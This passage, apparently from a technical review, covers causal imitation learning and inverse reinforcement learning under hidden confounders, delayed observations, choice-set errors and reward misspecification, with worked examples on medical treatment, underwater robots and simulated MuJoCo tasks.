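$$(Y\perp X\mid Z)\quad\text{in the diagram without the arrows leaving } X$$

where $X$ is the action and $Y$ is the reward. The condition says that, once $Z$ is known, nothing that influenced the expert's choice is connected to the reward except through the action. For a single decision, Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner who knows only the diagram and the data can be sure of matching the expert if and only if such a set exists. The learner then chooses each action as often as the expert did for the same values of $Z$.

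The treatment data fail this test because blood pressure affects both the doctors' choice and the patient's recovery. If the doctors had chosen according to something irrelevant to recovery, such as which drug was nearer, leaving it out of the record would do no harm.

A hidden variable is also harmless if the learner can infer it from the recorded ones. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to car horns that the learner can't hear. The positions of the surrounding cars determine whether a horn sounds, so a learner with cameras on every side can match the driver. Without the side cameras, it succeeds only half the time.

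Using more of the recorded variables can make imitation worse. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the braking of a car in the next lane depends on the tail light and the weather, neither of which is recorded. The weather also affects the reward. If that car brakes when no tail light is on, bad weather is a likely reason. Once the learner takes the braking into account, the tail light and the weather are therefore linked, and the human driver's action contains information about the weather that a copied action doesn't. A learner that ignored the braking matched the driver's distribution of rewards almost exactly, with a total difference of 0.002, while the difference for a learner that used it was 0.29.

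If no suitable set exists, the learner may still be able to match the expert by using the recorded probabilities. Suppose a treatment affects recovery only through the patient's blood pressure an hour later, which the database does record. If the learner can work out that B would bring 80% of patients to a normal pressure and A 60%, and the doctors achieve 70%, then it can match them by giving each treatment to a random half of patients. But if the doctors achieve 90% by choosing the right treatment for each patient, the learner can't match them by mixing treatments at random, because no mixture achieves more than 80%.

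Kumor and colleagues extend the test to several decisions in a row. They check the last decision first and work backwards, replacing the expert's later choices with the learner's before checking each earlier one. The order matters because a good later decision can make an earlier mistake harmless. For example, if the second treatment alone determines recovery and the doctors chose it using only a recorded test, the learner doesn't need to know why they chose the first.

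### What hidden variables do to a learned reward

These conditions apply to learners that copy actions directly. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that learning a reward first doesn't avoid the problem. In its example, a driver who hears the horns always earns the maximum reward of 1, so every recorded combination of traffic and acceleration has the same average reward. Standard IRL can then infer a constant reward, which gives no reason to prefer any action, and the resulting policy earns 0.5. The same could happen in the hospital if every patient recovers because the doctors choose correctly, since A and B then look equally good.

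They find a set of recorded variables that passes the test for several decisions and from which nothing can be removed. The learner can then write the expected reward of any policy that uses those variables in terms of that policy's occupancy measure, and apply existing IRL algorithms. If the learner also knows the general form of the reward, it may outperform a poor expert. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a simulation in which causal IRL did better than the expert, while causal copying only matched it.

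When no such set exists, the data may still put limits on the reward. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2024), use the following bounds for rewards between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde R(s,x)\,P(x\mid s)\ \le\ R(s,x)\ \le\ \tilde R(s,x)\,P(x\mid s)+1-P(x\mid s)$$

Here $\tilde R(s,x)$ is the average reward when the expert chose action $x$ in state $s$, and $R(s,x)$ is the average if everyone in that state received $x$. Suppose every patient in the treatment data recovered. Then giving everyone A would cure between 25% and 100% of patients, and giving everyone B would cure between 75% and 100%. If the wrong treatment never works, the true figures are 25% and 75%. In that case, a learner who doesn't know the blood pressures does best by giving everyone B, which cures 75% of patients, while the doctors cure them all.

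The paper proves a general version of this result. If hidden variables can affect both the reward and the next state, there is always an environment that fits the data and in which every policy available to the learner does worse than the expert. The learner is therefore not guaranteed to match the expert, although it may still do well in a particular environment.

Ruan and colleagues also give algorithms for cases where hidden variables affect only the reward or only the next state. These algorithms plan for the worst environment that fits the data, and they guarantee expert performance only if the learner does at least as well as the expert in that environment. When hidden variables affect the reward, the learner has to make up for its worse choices by reaching rewarding states more often than the expert did, which is impossible when there is only one choice, as in the treatment example.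 In simulations of driving and medical treatment, the algorithms did better than standard imitation methods.

### Longer tasks and other kinds of hidden influence

The early causal methods work poorly on long tasks. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) tested them on simulated robots in mazes, with hidden influences such as wind. The wind affects a compass reading, so the reading is associated with the expert's turns even though it doesn't cause them. If a learner relies on the compass, it turns into walls when the wind changes.

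Causal copying achieved 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium-sized maze, 71% in a large one and 31% with a humanoid robot, which needed over 1,000 steps. Small errors accumulated until the robot reached places that the demonstrations didn't cover. Tagor and colleagues combined the causal test with newer IRL algorithms and checked a short window of recent steps instead of the whole task. Their methods achieved about 90% of the expert's success rate on average, while methods that ignored the hidden influences almost always failed.

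The researchers designed these tasks with misleading associations that change between training and testing, so the results don't show how often ordinary methods fail in practice. The new methods also require a known causal structure, and the short window is valid only if influences fade quickly enough. Minimum-perturbation IRL needs no causal diagram, which makes it easier to apply to hospital records, but it doesn't guarantee how a policy will perform.

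Some hidden influences affect the expert's actions without the expert knowing about them. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) covers both these influences and variables that only the expert saw. The method uses the earlier part of each trajectory as an instrument, which is something related to the current state but not to the noise now affecting the action. In simulated robot tasks, it outperformed earlier causal imitation methods.

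## Experts who act on delayed observations

When observations are delayed, the record can contain something the expert didn't know yet, whereas the doctors in the treatment example knew something their database left out. Suppose an operator on a ship steers an underwater robot along a passage, using video that arrives one step late. At every step, rocks block one side of the passage and the other side is clear. The clear side stays the same from one step to the next 75% of the time, whatever the robot does. The operator always steers towards the side that looks clear in the video.

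The robot's log pairs each turn with the true position of the rocks at that moment. In this log, the robot turns to the clear side (option B) 75% of the time and into the rocks (option A) 25%. Standard IRL therefore infers a reward gap of 1.10 in favour of the clear side, as if the operator only mildly disliked hitting rocks. It would infer the same gap even if a single collision could destroy the robot, because an operator watching the delayed video can't choose the clear side more than 75% of the time. If the learner instead pairs each turn with the image on the operator's screen, the apparent errors disappear.

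An operator who follows the maximum-entropy model also makes some real errors. Suppose the true reward gap is 6. When the left side looks clear, the operator knows there is a 75% chance that it still is, so the expected advantage of turning left is $0.75\times6-0.25\times6=3$. The operator therefore turns towards the side that looks clear 95.3% of the time. A learner that pairs turns with images infers a gap of $\ln(0.953/0.047)\approx3$, which is the gap in expected reward. To recover the true gap of 6, the learner must also account for the operator's uncertainty by dividing by $0.75-0.25=0.5$.

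### Late views, late responses and wrong clocks

The video feed is an example of an observation delay, where the expert sees old states. With an action delay, the expert sees the present but the robot responds late. With a misaligned recording, neither the expert nor the robot is delayed, but the log pairs actions with states from the wrong moment. With a reward delay, only the reward arrives late.

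The table shows what standard IRL infers in each case if the true gap is 6, the delay is one step and the discount factor is 0.9.

| What is late | State paired with each turn | Turns that match the paired state | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's view | True state when the robot turned | 72.6% | 0.98 |
| Operator's view | State on the screen | 95.3% | 3.00 |
| Robot's response | True state when the robot turned | 72.6% | 0.98 |
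| Robot's response | State when the operator gave the command | 95.3% | 3.00 |
| Nothing, but the log is misaligned | True state one step after the turn | 74.9% | 1.09 |
| Reward | True state when the robot turned | 99.6% | 5.40 |

The results for delayed observations and delayed actions are the same because the two delays are equivalent. *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) shows how to turn a problem with either delay into an undelayed problem with more states. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sintes, Bušić and Zhu, 2026) proves a stronger result, that the same policy produces the same distribution of trajectories under both delays. Whether observations take $k$ steps to arrive or actions take $k$ steps to work, an action that takes effect at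 time $t$ can depend only on observations up to $t-k$ and on the expert's own actions up to $t-1$.

The two delays also add up. If the video is two steps late and the motors respond three steps late, the operator is in the same position as one with a five-step video delay and motors that respond instantly. The proof requires fixed delays, commands that take effect in the order given, and an expert who remembers past commands. The expert must also choose the first few actions from the same information in both cases, which Sintes and colleagues call arguably their strongest assumption.

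The equivalence can fail when the expert receives other signals. Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that an agent with delayed observations but immediate rewards learns something about the current state from the reward. For example, an operator who hears the robot scrape a rock knows about the collision before the video shows it. The learner then has to include the sound in what the operator knew.

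A misaligned recording needs a different correction, because the expert was never uncertain. The learner only has to shift the log by one step, and the inferred gap is then 6 without any division. Confusing a misaligned log with a real delay can double or halve the inferred gap. Suppose instead that 95.3% of the recorded turns match the state one step earlier. The true gap is 6 if the operator's view was late, but 3 if the log was misaligned. More data from the passage won't help distinguish the two cases, because the rocks move in the same way whatever the robot does.

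The robot's position can show whether the log pairs actions with the correct states. In a correctly aligned log, the robot moves in the step after it begins a turn. If the log pairs each turn with the following state, the robot seems to have moved already when the turn begins.

A late reward changes an expert's behaviour very little. If every reward arrives $k$ steps late, its discounted value is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, so the learner underestimates all the rewards by that factor. "Delayed reward" can also mean a reward that comes only at the end of a long task, such as a win at chess. Liotet treats this as a separate problem. Zhan and colleagues cite two methods by Sanjay Krishnan and colleagues for robot tasks with delayed rewards, HIRL (2016) and SWIRL (2019). Both divide a long task into stages, which doesn't help a learner whose expert saw old states.

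### The augmented state

In the passage, the operator needs only the last image, because the rocks move independently of the robot. Usually the expert's recent actions matter too. Suppose the video is two steps late and shows the robot in cell 3 of a corridor. The robot is probably now in cell 5 if the operator has since sent two forward commands, or in cell 1 if both were backward. The operator's choice of next command will seem inconsistent to a learner that has only the old image.

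The usual solution is the augmented state, which combines the last state the expert observed with the actions taken since then:

$$x_t=(s_{t-\Delta},\,a_{t-\Delta},\,\dots,\,a_{t-1})$$

This restores the Markov property, so the learner can apply the maximum-entropy formula with $x$ in place of $s$. The augmented state also determines the expert's belief about the current state. To calculate it, the learner starts from the observed state and applies the known dynamics once for each action:

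$$b(s_t\mid x_t)=\sum_{s_{t-\Delta+1},\dots,s_{t-1}}\ \prod_{i=t-\Delta}^{t-1}P(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i)$$

For example, if each forward command works 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, the belief after two such commands is 81% for cell 5, 18% for cell 4 and 1% for cell 3.

The expert's reward for an action is then the average over this belief:

$$r_\Delta(x_t,a_t)=\sum_{s}b(s\mid x_t)\,r(s,a_t)$$

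If collecting a sample is worth 10 in cell 5 and nothing elsewhere, an operator who tries it now expects 8.1.

A learner who wants the true reward $r$ has to undo this averaging, as the division by 0.5 does in the passage. This becomes less reliable as the delay grows, because the old view contains less information about the present. With a delay of five steps, the side that looked clear is still clear only 51.6% of the time, so the learner must multiply the gap in expected reward by 32, which multiplies any sampling error by 32 too. With 10,000 turns, a conventional 95% interval for a true gap of 6 runs from about 5.8 to 6.2 when the delay is one step and 4.7 to 7.3 when it is five. If the clear side changed completely at random, no amount of data would reveal the gap.

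Longer delays also greatly increase the number of augmented states. A grid with 36 cells and four possible moves has about 37,000 augmented states with a delay of five steps and about 38 million with a delay of ten. If the dynamics are deterministic, however, the expert can work out the current state exactly. Liotet notes that the expert can then do as well as one with no delay.

An expert's observations may be noisy as well as delayed. *Markov decision processes with noise-corrupted and delayed state observations* (1999) shows that the expert then needs both a belief about the state $k$ steps ago and all the actions taken since. When the delay varies, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) adds the number of steps since the last new observation.

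### Inverse delayed reinforcement learning

Zhan and colleagues use augmented states in a method they call Inverse Delayed Reinforcement Learning (IDRL). The learner knows the delay, which is constant, and can practise in an environment with the same delay. It doesn't calculate the belief. It gives the augmented state directly to neural networks, and training alternates between the reward and the policy:

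1. The learner acts in the environment and stores the augmented states and actions that result.
2. It rebuilds the expert's augmented states by attaching the actions taken during the delay to each old state in the demonstrations.
3. It trains a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the expert.
4. It converts the discriminator's output into a reward and improves the policy by reinforcement learning.

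The discriminator has the form

$$D(x,a)=\frac{e^{R(x,a)}}{e^{R(x,a)}+\pi(a\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's current policy and $R$ is a neural network. Apart from a small constant that prevents numerical errors, the reward for the policy update is

$$\hat R(x,a)=\ln D(x,a)-\ln\big(1-D(x,a)\big)=R(x,a)-\ln\pi(a\mid x)$$

For example, if $e^{R}$ is 0.6 for an action that the policy chooses 20% of the time, the discriminator gives a 75% probability that the action came from the expert. The reward is then $\ln 3\approx1.10$, which encourages the policy to choose the action more often.

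The learner reuses stored experience from earlier versions of its policy, so it needs less new practice. In theory, it should reweight this experience to match the current policy. Zhan and colleagues leave out the weights because they are hard to estimate and the method works better in practice without them. Two extra terms in the discriminator's training objective keep training stable. For the policy update, the learner also trains on a version of the task with a shorter delay and uses what it learns there to help with the full delay.

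If training succeeds completely, the learner behaves exactly like the expert, and the best possible discriminator gives a probability of one half everywhere. The formula for $D$ then implies that

$$R(x,a)=\ln\pi_E(a\mid x)$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The network has therefore learned the log-probabilities of the expert's actions, which is only one of the many rewards that Cao and colleagues' formula allows. It mixes immediate reward with future value and includes the expert's uncertainty about the current state.

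In the passage, this gives a gap of 3 instead of 6. A learner can use the smaller gap to copy the operator as long as the delay stays the same. If a faster link removed the delay, the operator would turn to the clear side 99.8% of the time, but a learner using a gap of 3 would predict 95.3%.

### Two bounds that don't settle the question

Zhan and colleagues say their theory shows that a learner does better with augmented states than with the old states alone. They begin with a bound on the difference between the two rewards:

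$$\big|R_\Delta(x_t,a_t)-R(s_{t-\Delta},a_t)\big|\le \Delta\,L_R\,L_T$$

Here $L_T$ limits how far the state can move in one step on average, and $L_R$ limits how much the reward can change per unit of distance. For example, if a robot moves at most 0.1 metres per step and its reward changes by at most 2 per metre, then a delay of ten steps changes the reward by at most 2.

This bound makes sense, but it applies to a single reward function evaluated at two different times. A learner trained only on old states could infer a completely different function, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

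The next bound concerns the values of the two resulting policies:

$$\big|V^{\pi_\Delta}(x_t)-V^{\pi}(x_t)\big|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\big[R_{\max}+\Delta\,L_R\,L_T\big]$$

With no delay, the augmented state is the same as the old state, so the difference should be zero. The bound still allows a difference of $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 if the largest reward is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, no two policies can differ by more than that, so the bound gives no information. It also limits only the size of the difference, so it would still hold if the policy based on old states were better.

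A simpler argument does support augmented states. A policy that receives the augmented state can ignore the recent actions, so the best such policy is at least as good as the best policy that uses only the old state. In the corridor it is clearly better, because the right command depends on where the robot has gone since the last image. But a learner with few demonstrations may not find this best policy.

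### Experiments with simulated robots

Zhan and colleagues tested IDRL on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In one task, a robot had to balance a pendulum. In the other four, a robot had to move forwards on one, two or four legs, or as a two-legged "cheetah". The expert was a policy trained to act under the same delay of 5, 10 or 25 steps.

They compared IDRL with three methods that used only the old states. Like IDRL, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) and Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) train a discriminator and a policy. Behavioural cloning learns to predict the expert's actions directly. The table shows average returns for a delay of 10 steps, measured with the simulator's own reward. All columns except the last use 1,000 demonstrations, and the expert's average return is calculated from those demonstrations.

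| Task | Expert | IDRL | AIRL | DAC | Behavioural cloning | IDRL, 10 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 681 | 868 | 29 | 23 | 21 | 934 |
| Hopper | 3,492 | 3,322 | 183 | 120 | 14 | 1,009 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,986 | 5,061 | 0 | −235 | 794 | 41 |
| Walker2d | 4,492 | 4,284 | 137 | 315 | 764 | 1,015 |
| Ant | 3,619 | 3,950 | 1,004 | −63 | 799 | 933 |

With 1,000 demonstrations, IDRL came close to or exceeded the expert's average return on every task. At the other delays, it achieved at least 73% of the expert's return. The expert did much worse with long delays. In Hopper, its average return fell from 3,739 with a delay of 5 steps to 2,107 with a delay of 25.

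With only 10 demonstrations, IDRL did well on the pendulum but poorly elsewhere. Its returns in Hopper, Walker2d and Ant were about 1,000. These simulations give a point for every step on which the robot stays upright, usually for up to 1,000 steps, so the robots may have learned to do little else. The same is probably true of AIRL in Ant, where it slightly outperformed IDRL with a return of 1,004.

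Using 100 demonstrations helped only a little. IDRL's return rose to 1,716 in Hopper but was −11 in HalfCheetah and 920 in Ant. Zhan and colleagues write that behavioural cloning did better than IDRL in HalfCheetah when demonstrations were limited, but in their table behavioural cloning did slightly worse with both 10 and 100 demonstrations.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the learned reward. The other methods lacked the recent actions both when learning a reward and when controlling the robot. Even with a perfect reward, a policy given only a leg's position from ten steps ago may be unable to keep the robot upright. The methods also used different reinforcement-learning algorithms, and only IDRL's was designed for delays.

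A fairer test would give every policy the augmented state and vary only the reward's input. A comparison with behavioural cloning on augmented states would show whether learning a reward helps at all.

Zhan and colleagues also measured only returns and didn't compare the learned rewards with the simulator's. A high return shows that the policy learned the task under the original delay, but the learned reward might still lead to poor behaviour with a shorter delay or a different robot.

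### Human reaction times

People act on old information even when no video link delays what they see. Liotet cites an estimate that motion information takes about 100 milliseconds to travel from the eye to the brain's higher visual areas, and studies that put some people's average reaction time at 250 milliseconds. In a video game that shows 60 images per second, a player with that reaction time is responding to an image from 15 frames earlier.

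Researchers who study human movement usually use inverse optimal control, a close relative of IRL that infers the costs a person is trying to minimise. They also build forward models, which start from an assumed cost and predict the movement. *Optimal Control Predicts Human Performance on Objects with Internal Degrees of Freedom* compares the predictions of a forward model with a 100-millisecond delay to the paths of people's hands.

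A delay can make an expert look careless. *WheelCon* (2018) describes a driving game in which players steer along a winding trail. The player's internal delay and any delay the researchers add make up a total of $T$ steps. If the trail shifts by at most 1 unit per step, the smallest worst-case error that any player can guarantee is $T$ units. With a total delay of three steps, even a perfect player may be 3 units off the trail. A learner that assumed instant reactions would infer that the player didn't mind errors of that size.

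Some models include the delay in the cost function instead. In one version of the model in *An Optimal Control Model of Mouse Pointing Using the LQR* (2020), the cost function during the reaction time does not penalize distance from the target but heavily penalizes jerk (sudden changes in acceleration), so the pointer stays still at first. This reproduces the movement, but the early penalties reflect the user's reaction time rather than what the user wants. If a warning signal let the user react sooner, a learner that treated these penalties as preferences would still predict the old pause.

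Measuring the delay separately avoids this confusion. In *Using Optimal Control to Disambiguate the Effect of Depression*, people first did a task that measured how quickly they perceived a car's movement and how quickly they could act. They then drove a car towards a target and had to stop it. The researchers used the measured speeds when inferring how far from the target each person meant to stop and how much effort they were willing to make.

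A learner that ignores an expert's reaction delay could mistake slow reactions for a different goal. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 2 metres in 0.2 seconds. If the driver brakes 0.2 seconds late and stops 2 metres too far along, the learner will infer that the driver meant to stop there.

Other methods from this field model noise in what people perceive. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, infer costs while allowing for noise that grows with the strength of the signal. They distinguish what the person knows from what the researcher can observe. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* does the same for people who track a moving target with a mouse and have only an uncertain impression of its position, which the researcher knows exactly. Straub,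 Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, extend this approach to more complicated dynamics and to cases where the researcher can't observe the person's actions directly.

These methods could in principle handle a known, fixed delay. The learner would add the last few states to the model's description of the present and assume the person observes only the oldest of them. The person would then have to estimate the current state, as they do when their observations are noisy.

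### Unknown and varying delays

If the delay is constant but unknown, the learner can try several values and see which one makes the expert's behaviour most consistent. In the passage, the operator who always follows the screen matches the true state 75% of the time with no shift, 100% with a shift of one step, 75% with two and 62.5% with three, so the learner would correctly choose one step. As before, it would still need other evidence to tell whether the expert saw the state late or the log was misaligned.

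A varying delay is harder to handle. Suppose the video is on time for half the turns and one step late for the rest, and the learner doesn't know which turns are late. The operator's turns then match the current state 87.5% of the time, and the previous state equally often. If the learner assumed either fixed delay, it would infer a gap of $\ln 7\approx1.95$, even though the operator always followed the screen. If the log recorded the time of each image on the screen, the learner could pair every turn with the right image. As of 2023, Liotet knew of no reinforcement learning research on observation or action delays of unknown length.

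Some later work avoids estimating the delay precisely. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* introduces Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), a method for robots whose human supervisors step in late. A late supervisor demonstrates how to recover from a large error but not how to correct a small one. The robot's mistake may also have happened long before the supervisor took over. If the robot makes ten decisions per second and the supervisor reacts after two seconds, any of the last 20 decisions could be the bad one.

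LfDI learns from when and where the supervisor takes over, and it treats a much longer stretch before each takeover as potentially bad than earlier methods did. It doesn't rely on exact estimates of the delay, because people are often bad at estimating it. The method improves the robot's policy, but a learner inferring the supervisor's reward would still have to decide whether a late takeover meant slow reactions or tolerance for small errors.

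Delays can also occur together with unrecorded variables. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) gives the example of a driver who judges how slippery the road is from how the wheels gripped a moment ago. The data contain only noisy signs of that grip, such as measured wheel slip. Bo and Ghassami show that a learner that copies the driver's recorded choices can end up with a biased policy when conditions change, however much data it has.

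Suppose 60% of roads are slippery, and drivers brake early on slippery roads and late on dry ones. Drivers also slow down when a road is slippery, so 80% of the recordings at high speed come from dry roads. A learner that uses only speed as input will learn to brake late at high speed. If it then controls a car that drives fast on every road, it will brake too late on 60% of them.

Bo and Ghassami's method, CausIL, instead estimates what the driver would do most often if someone set the car's speed without regard to the road. In this example, that action is braking early. CausIL makes this estimate from the noisy measurements, which is possible only if the measurements relate to the hidden variable in certain ways. In tests on partly simulated hospital data, it performed better under changed conditions than direct copying did. Like LfDI, it produces a policy rather than a reward.

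## How far a wrong model of the expert distorts the reward

A model of the expert that omits a supply limit, a tunnel or a slow video link is wrong, or "misspecified". The learner can correct for the omission only if the missing factor has been identified. Otherwise, the questions are how wrong the inferred reward can be, and whether a nearly correct model at least produces a nearly correct reward.

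### Options the expert didn't have

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies learners that are wrong about the choice set, meaning everything the expert could have done. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one the shopper notices. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered a cheaper packet will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

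A learner can make the same mistake with the 25/75 treatment data. Doctors whose true reward favours B by 2 give it to 88% of patients when it is in stock. If B is out of stock on 15% of days, its overall share falls to 75%, and a learner unaware of the shortage infers a gap of 1.10. If B is out of stock on half of all days, its share falls to 44%, and the learner wrongly concludes that A is better by 0.24.

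Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by whether the best option was available to the expert and by how the true and assumed choice sets overlap. They leave out cases where the expert does something the learner's model rules out, because the learner can then detect that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe policy.

The table illustrates their five classes with a taxi driver who wants short trips and always takes the quickest open road. The learner initially gives equal probability to the driver losing or gaining 0.1 units of reward per minute, and applies the maximum-entropy model at a temperature of 1. The two belief columns show the probability it assigns to the driver wanting short trips. The last column is from Freedman and colleagues' own experiments.

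| Class | Open roads (minutes) | Roads the learner assumes | Belief with the correct roads | Learner's belief | Average regret in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 20, 30, 40 | 20, 30 | 88% | 73% | 0.04 |
| A2 | 20, 30 | 20, 30, 40 | 73% | 88% | −0.04 |
| A3 | 20, 30 | 20, 40 | 73% | 88% | −0.001 |
| B2 | 30, 40 | 20, 30, 40 | 73% | 50% | 0.228 |
| B3 | 30, 40 | 20, 30 | 73% | 27% | 2.059 |

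In class A2, the closed road is one the driver wouldn't have taken anyway, so the learner infers the driver's preferences correctly but with too much confidence. In class B3, the quickest road is closed and the learner doesn't know about the slowest one. The driver's choice is the slowest road the learner considers, so the learner infers that the driver enjoys long trips. If the learner also knows about the slowest road (class B2), the driver appears to have passed up one quicker road and one slower road, and the learner learns nothing.

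An unknown hard constraint makes the learner's choice set too large, which leads to class A2 or B2. The learner usually infers the opposite of the truth only if its choice set also omits a real option. The doctors are an exception because, on days without B, their only option was the worst one in the learner's choice set.

The experiments used four simulated grids of 400 squares, with varying amounts of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in their choice set, and a robot used that route to infer how much the person minded lava and time. Regret is the reward the robot lost by acting on its belief instead of the belief it would have had if it had assumed the correct choice set, so a negative figure means the error helped.

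The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong choice set usually made no difference to what the robot did. The high average for B3 comes from a few very bad trials, one of which accounts for half of the total regret in that class. Such failures can happen in B3, but 24 trials per class are too few to estimate reliably how often.

Classes A1 and A2 have exactly opposite averages because swapping the true and assumed sets turns one class into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if each set is equally likely to be the true one and the expert would make the same choice from both. Neither condition holds when the learner misses a constraint that matters, because the assumed set is then always too large and the expert would choose differently without the constraint.

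A fifth grid had a more realistic error. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, so they demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and its regret was 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt, since this makes class B3 less likely. In the taxi example, adding the 40-minute road raises the learner's belief from 27% to 50%, which is an improvement because the learner is now uninformed rather than wrong. However, the learner still can't tell from a larger choice set that one of the options was closed.

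### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat all kinds of wrong model together. Let $f$ be the learner's model, which turns any reward into a policy, and let $g$ be the rule that the expert really follows. With unlimited data, a learner that observes an expert with true reward $R^*$ settles on a reward $\hat R$ that satisfies

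$$f(\hat R)=g(R^*)$$

The learner's model $f$ is robust to $g$ if $\hat R$ is close enough to $R^*$ for every true reward $R^*$. The definition also requires that $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ produces, and that $\hat R$ would be close enough if $f$ were correct.

The 2023 paper counts two rewards as "close enough" if they have the same optimal policies or, by a stricter standard, if they rank all policies in the same order. The table shows which errors each model tolerates. Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy experts follow the same exponential formula, and the two models are identical for one-off choices. When choices come in sequence, a Boltzmann-rational expert values each action as if all later choices will be optimal.

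| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Wrong temperature only |
| Maximum-entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Wrong temperature only |

Suppose treatments A, B and C are worth 0, 1 and 2, and doctors give them to 20%, 10% and 70% of patients. A learner using the Boltzmann-rational model correctly infers that C is best, but wrongly ranks A above B.

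A wrong temperature is harmless here only when the learner infers the reward alone, because the error then multiplies every difference in reward by the same number. When the learner instead assumed a reward and looked for a limit, a wrong temperature led it to infer a cap that didn't exist.

### A distance between rewards

These standards don't distinguish a small error from a large one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure how far apart two rewards are. Euclidean distance doesn't work for this. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it a long way without changing how it ranks policies. A reward that favours treatment A by 0.01 is also close to one that favours treatment B by 0.01, even though they rank the treatments in opposite orders.

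Their measure is one of a family called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. It has three steps:

1. Find all the rewards that differ from the given one only by potential shaping and by redistribution among next states, and take the smallest, $c(R)$.
2. Divide $c(R)$ by its length, unless it is zero.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

If neither reward reduces to zero, this gives

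$$d(R_1,R_2)=\frac12\left\lVert\frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert}-\frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert}\right\rVert$$

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. If only one of the rewards makes every policy equally good, the distance is 0.5.

Suppose three treatments have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a learner infers rewards of 1, 0 and 2. The learner has identified the best treatment but swapped the other two, and the learned rewards are exactly 0.5 away from the true ones. By Skalse and Abate's formula, a distance of 0.5 between two standardised rewards is an angle of 60 degrees, while orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart. Their description of rewards 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal, meaning almost unrelated, therefore overstates the difference. An error of 0.5 is serious, but the learned reward can still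 contain useful information.

The measure is meant to show whether the learned reward is safe to act on. In their longer treatment, Skalse and Abate prove that it bounds, from above and below and up to constant factors, the worst loss from choosing between policies by the learned reward instead of the true one.

The distance between two rewards doesn't measure how well either one predicts behaviour. With only two treatments, any two rewards that favour treatment B are at distance 0, even if one favours it by 1.10 and the other by 300, and those two predict different behaviour once a supply limit is lifted.

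### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

With this distance, Skalse and Abate call a model $\varepsilon$-robust to $g$ if the learned reward is never more than $\varepsilon$ from the true one. For the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models, they prove that this happens exactly when

$$g(R)=f(t(R))\quad\text{with}\quad d\big(R,t(R)\big)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } R$$

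In other words, the expert must behave exactly as the learner's model predicts for someone with a slightly different reward, given by the function $t$.

An expert can behave almost as the model predicts without meeting this condition. Doctors give B to 50.25% of patients when the gap is 0.01 in favour of B, and to 49.75% when it is 0.01 in favour of A, so an error of half a percentage point can reverse the ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous model has this weakness, including the maximum-entropy model. However small the difference between the expected and actual policies, the error in the inferred reward isn't guaranteed to be below 1.

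Ruling out tiny rewards doesn't help, because rewards of 5 for A and 5.01 for B are not small but still give the doctors almost no reason to choose one treatment over the other. The theorem holds whenever the learner considers every reward of some fixed size.

The result is less worrying for an expert with clear preferences. The ranking in the 25/75 data would reverse only if the share of B were wrong by more than 25 percentage points.

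In 2023, Skalse and Abate showed that even slight errors in the discount factor or the dynamics can change which policies look optimal, but they assumed that the learned reward would still be similar to the true one. In 2024, they proved that this similarity isn't guaranteed.

For the discount factor, the theorem covers any model that potential shaping doesn't affect, in any environment where actions influence what happens next. If the learner's discount factor differs at all from the expert's, no guarantee below 0.5 is possible.

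Suppose a robot can reach its goal directly, for a reward of 5, or through a corridor. Entering the corridor earns 900, and leaving it one step later incurs a penalty of 1,000. With the robot's discount factor of 0.89, the corridor is worth $900-890=10$, so the robot prefers it by 5. A learner correctly identifies this preference but assumes a discount factor of 0.9, so it learns a reward that favours the corridor by 5 at 0.9. Under the true reward, the corridor is worth $900-900=0$ at that discount factor, so the ranking is reversed and the direct route is better by 5.

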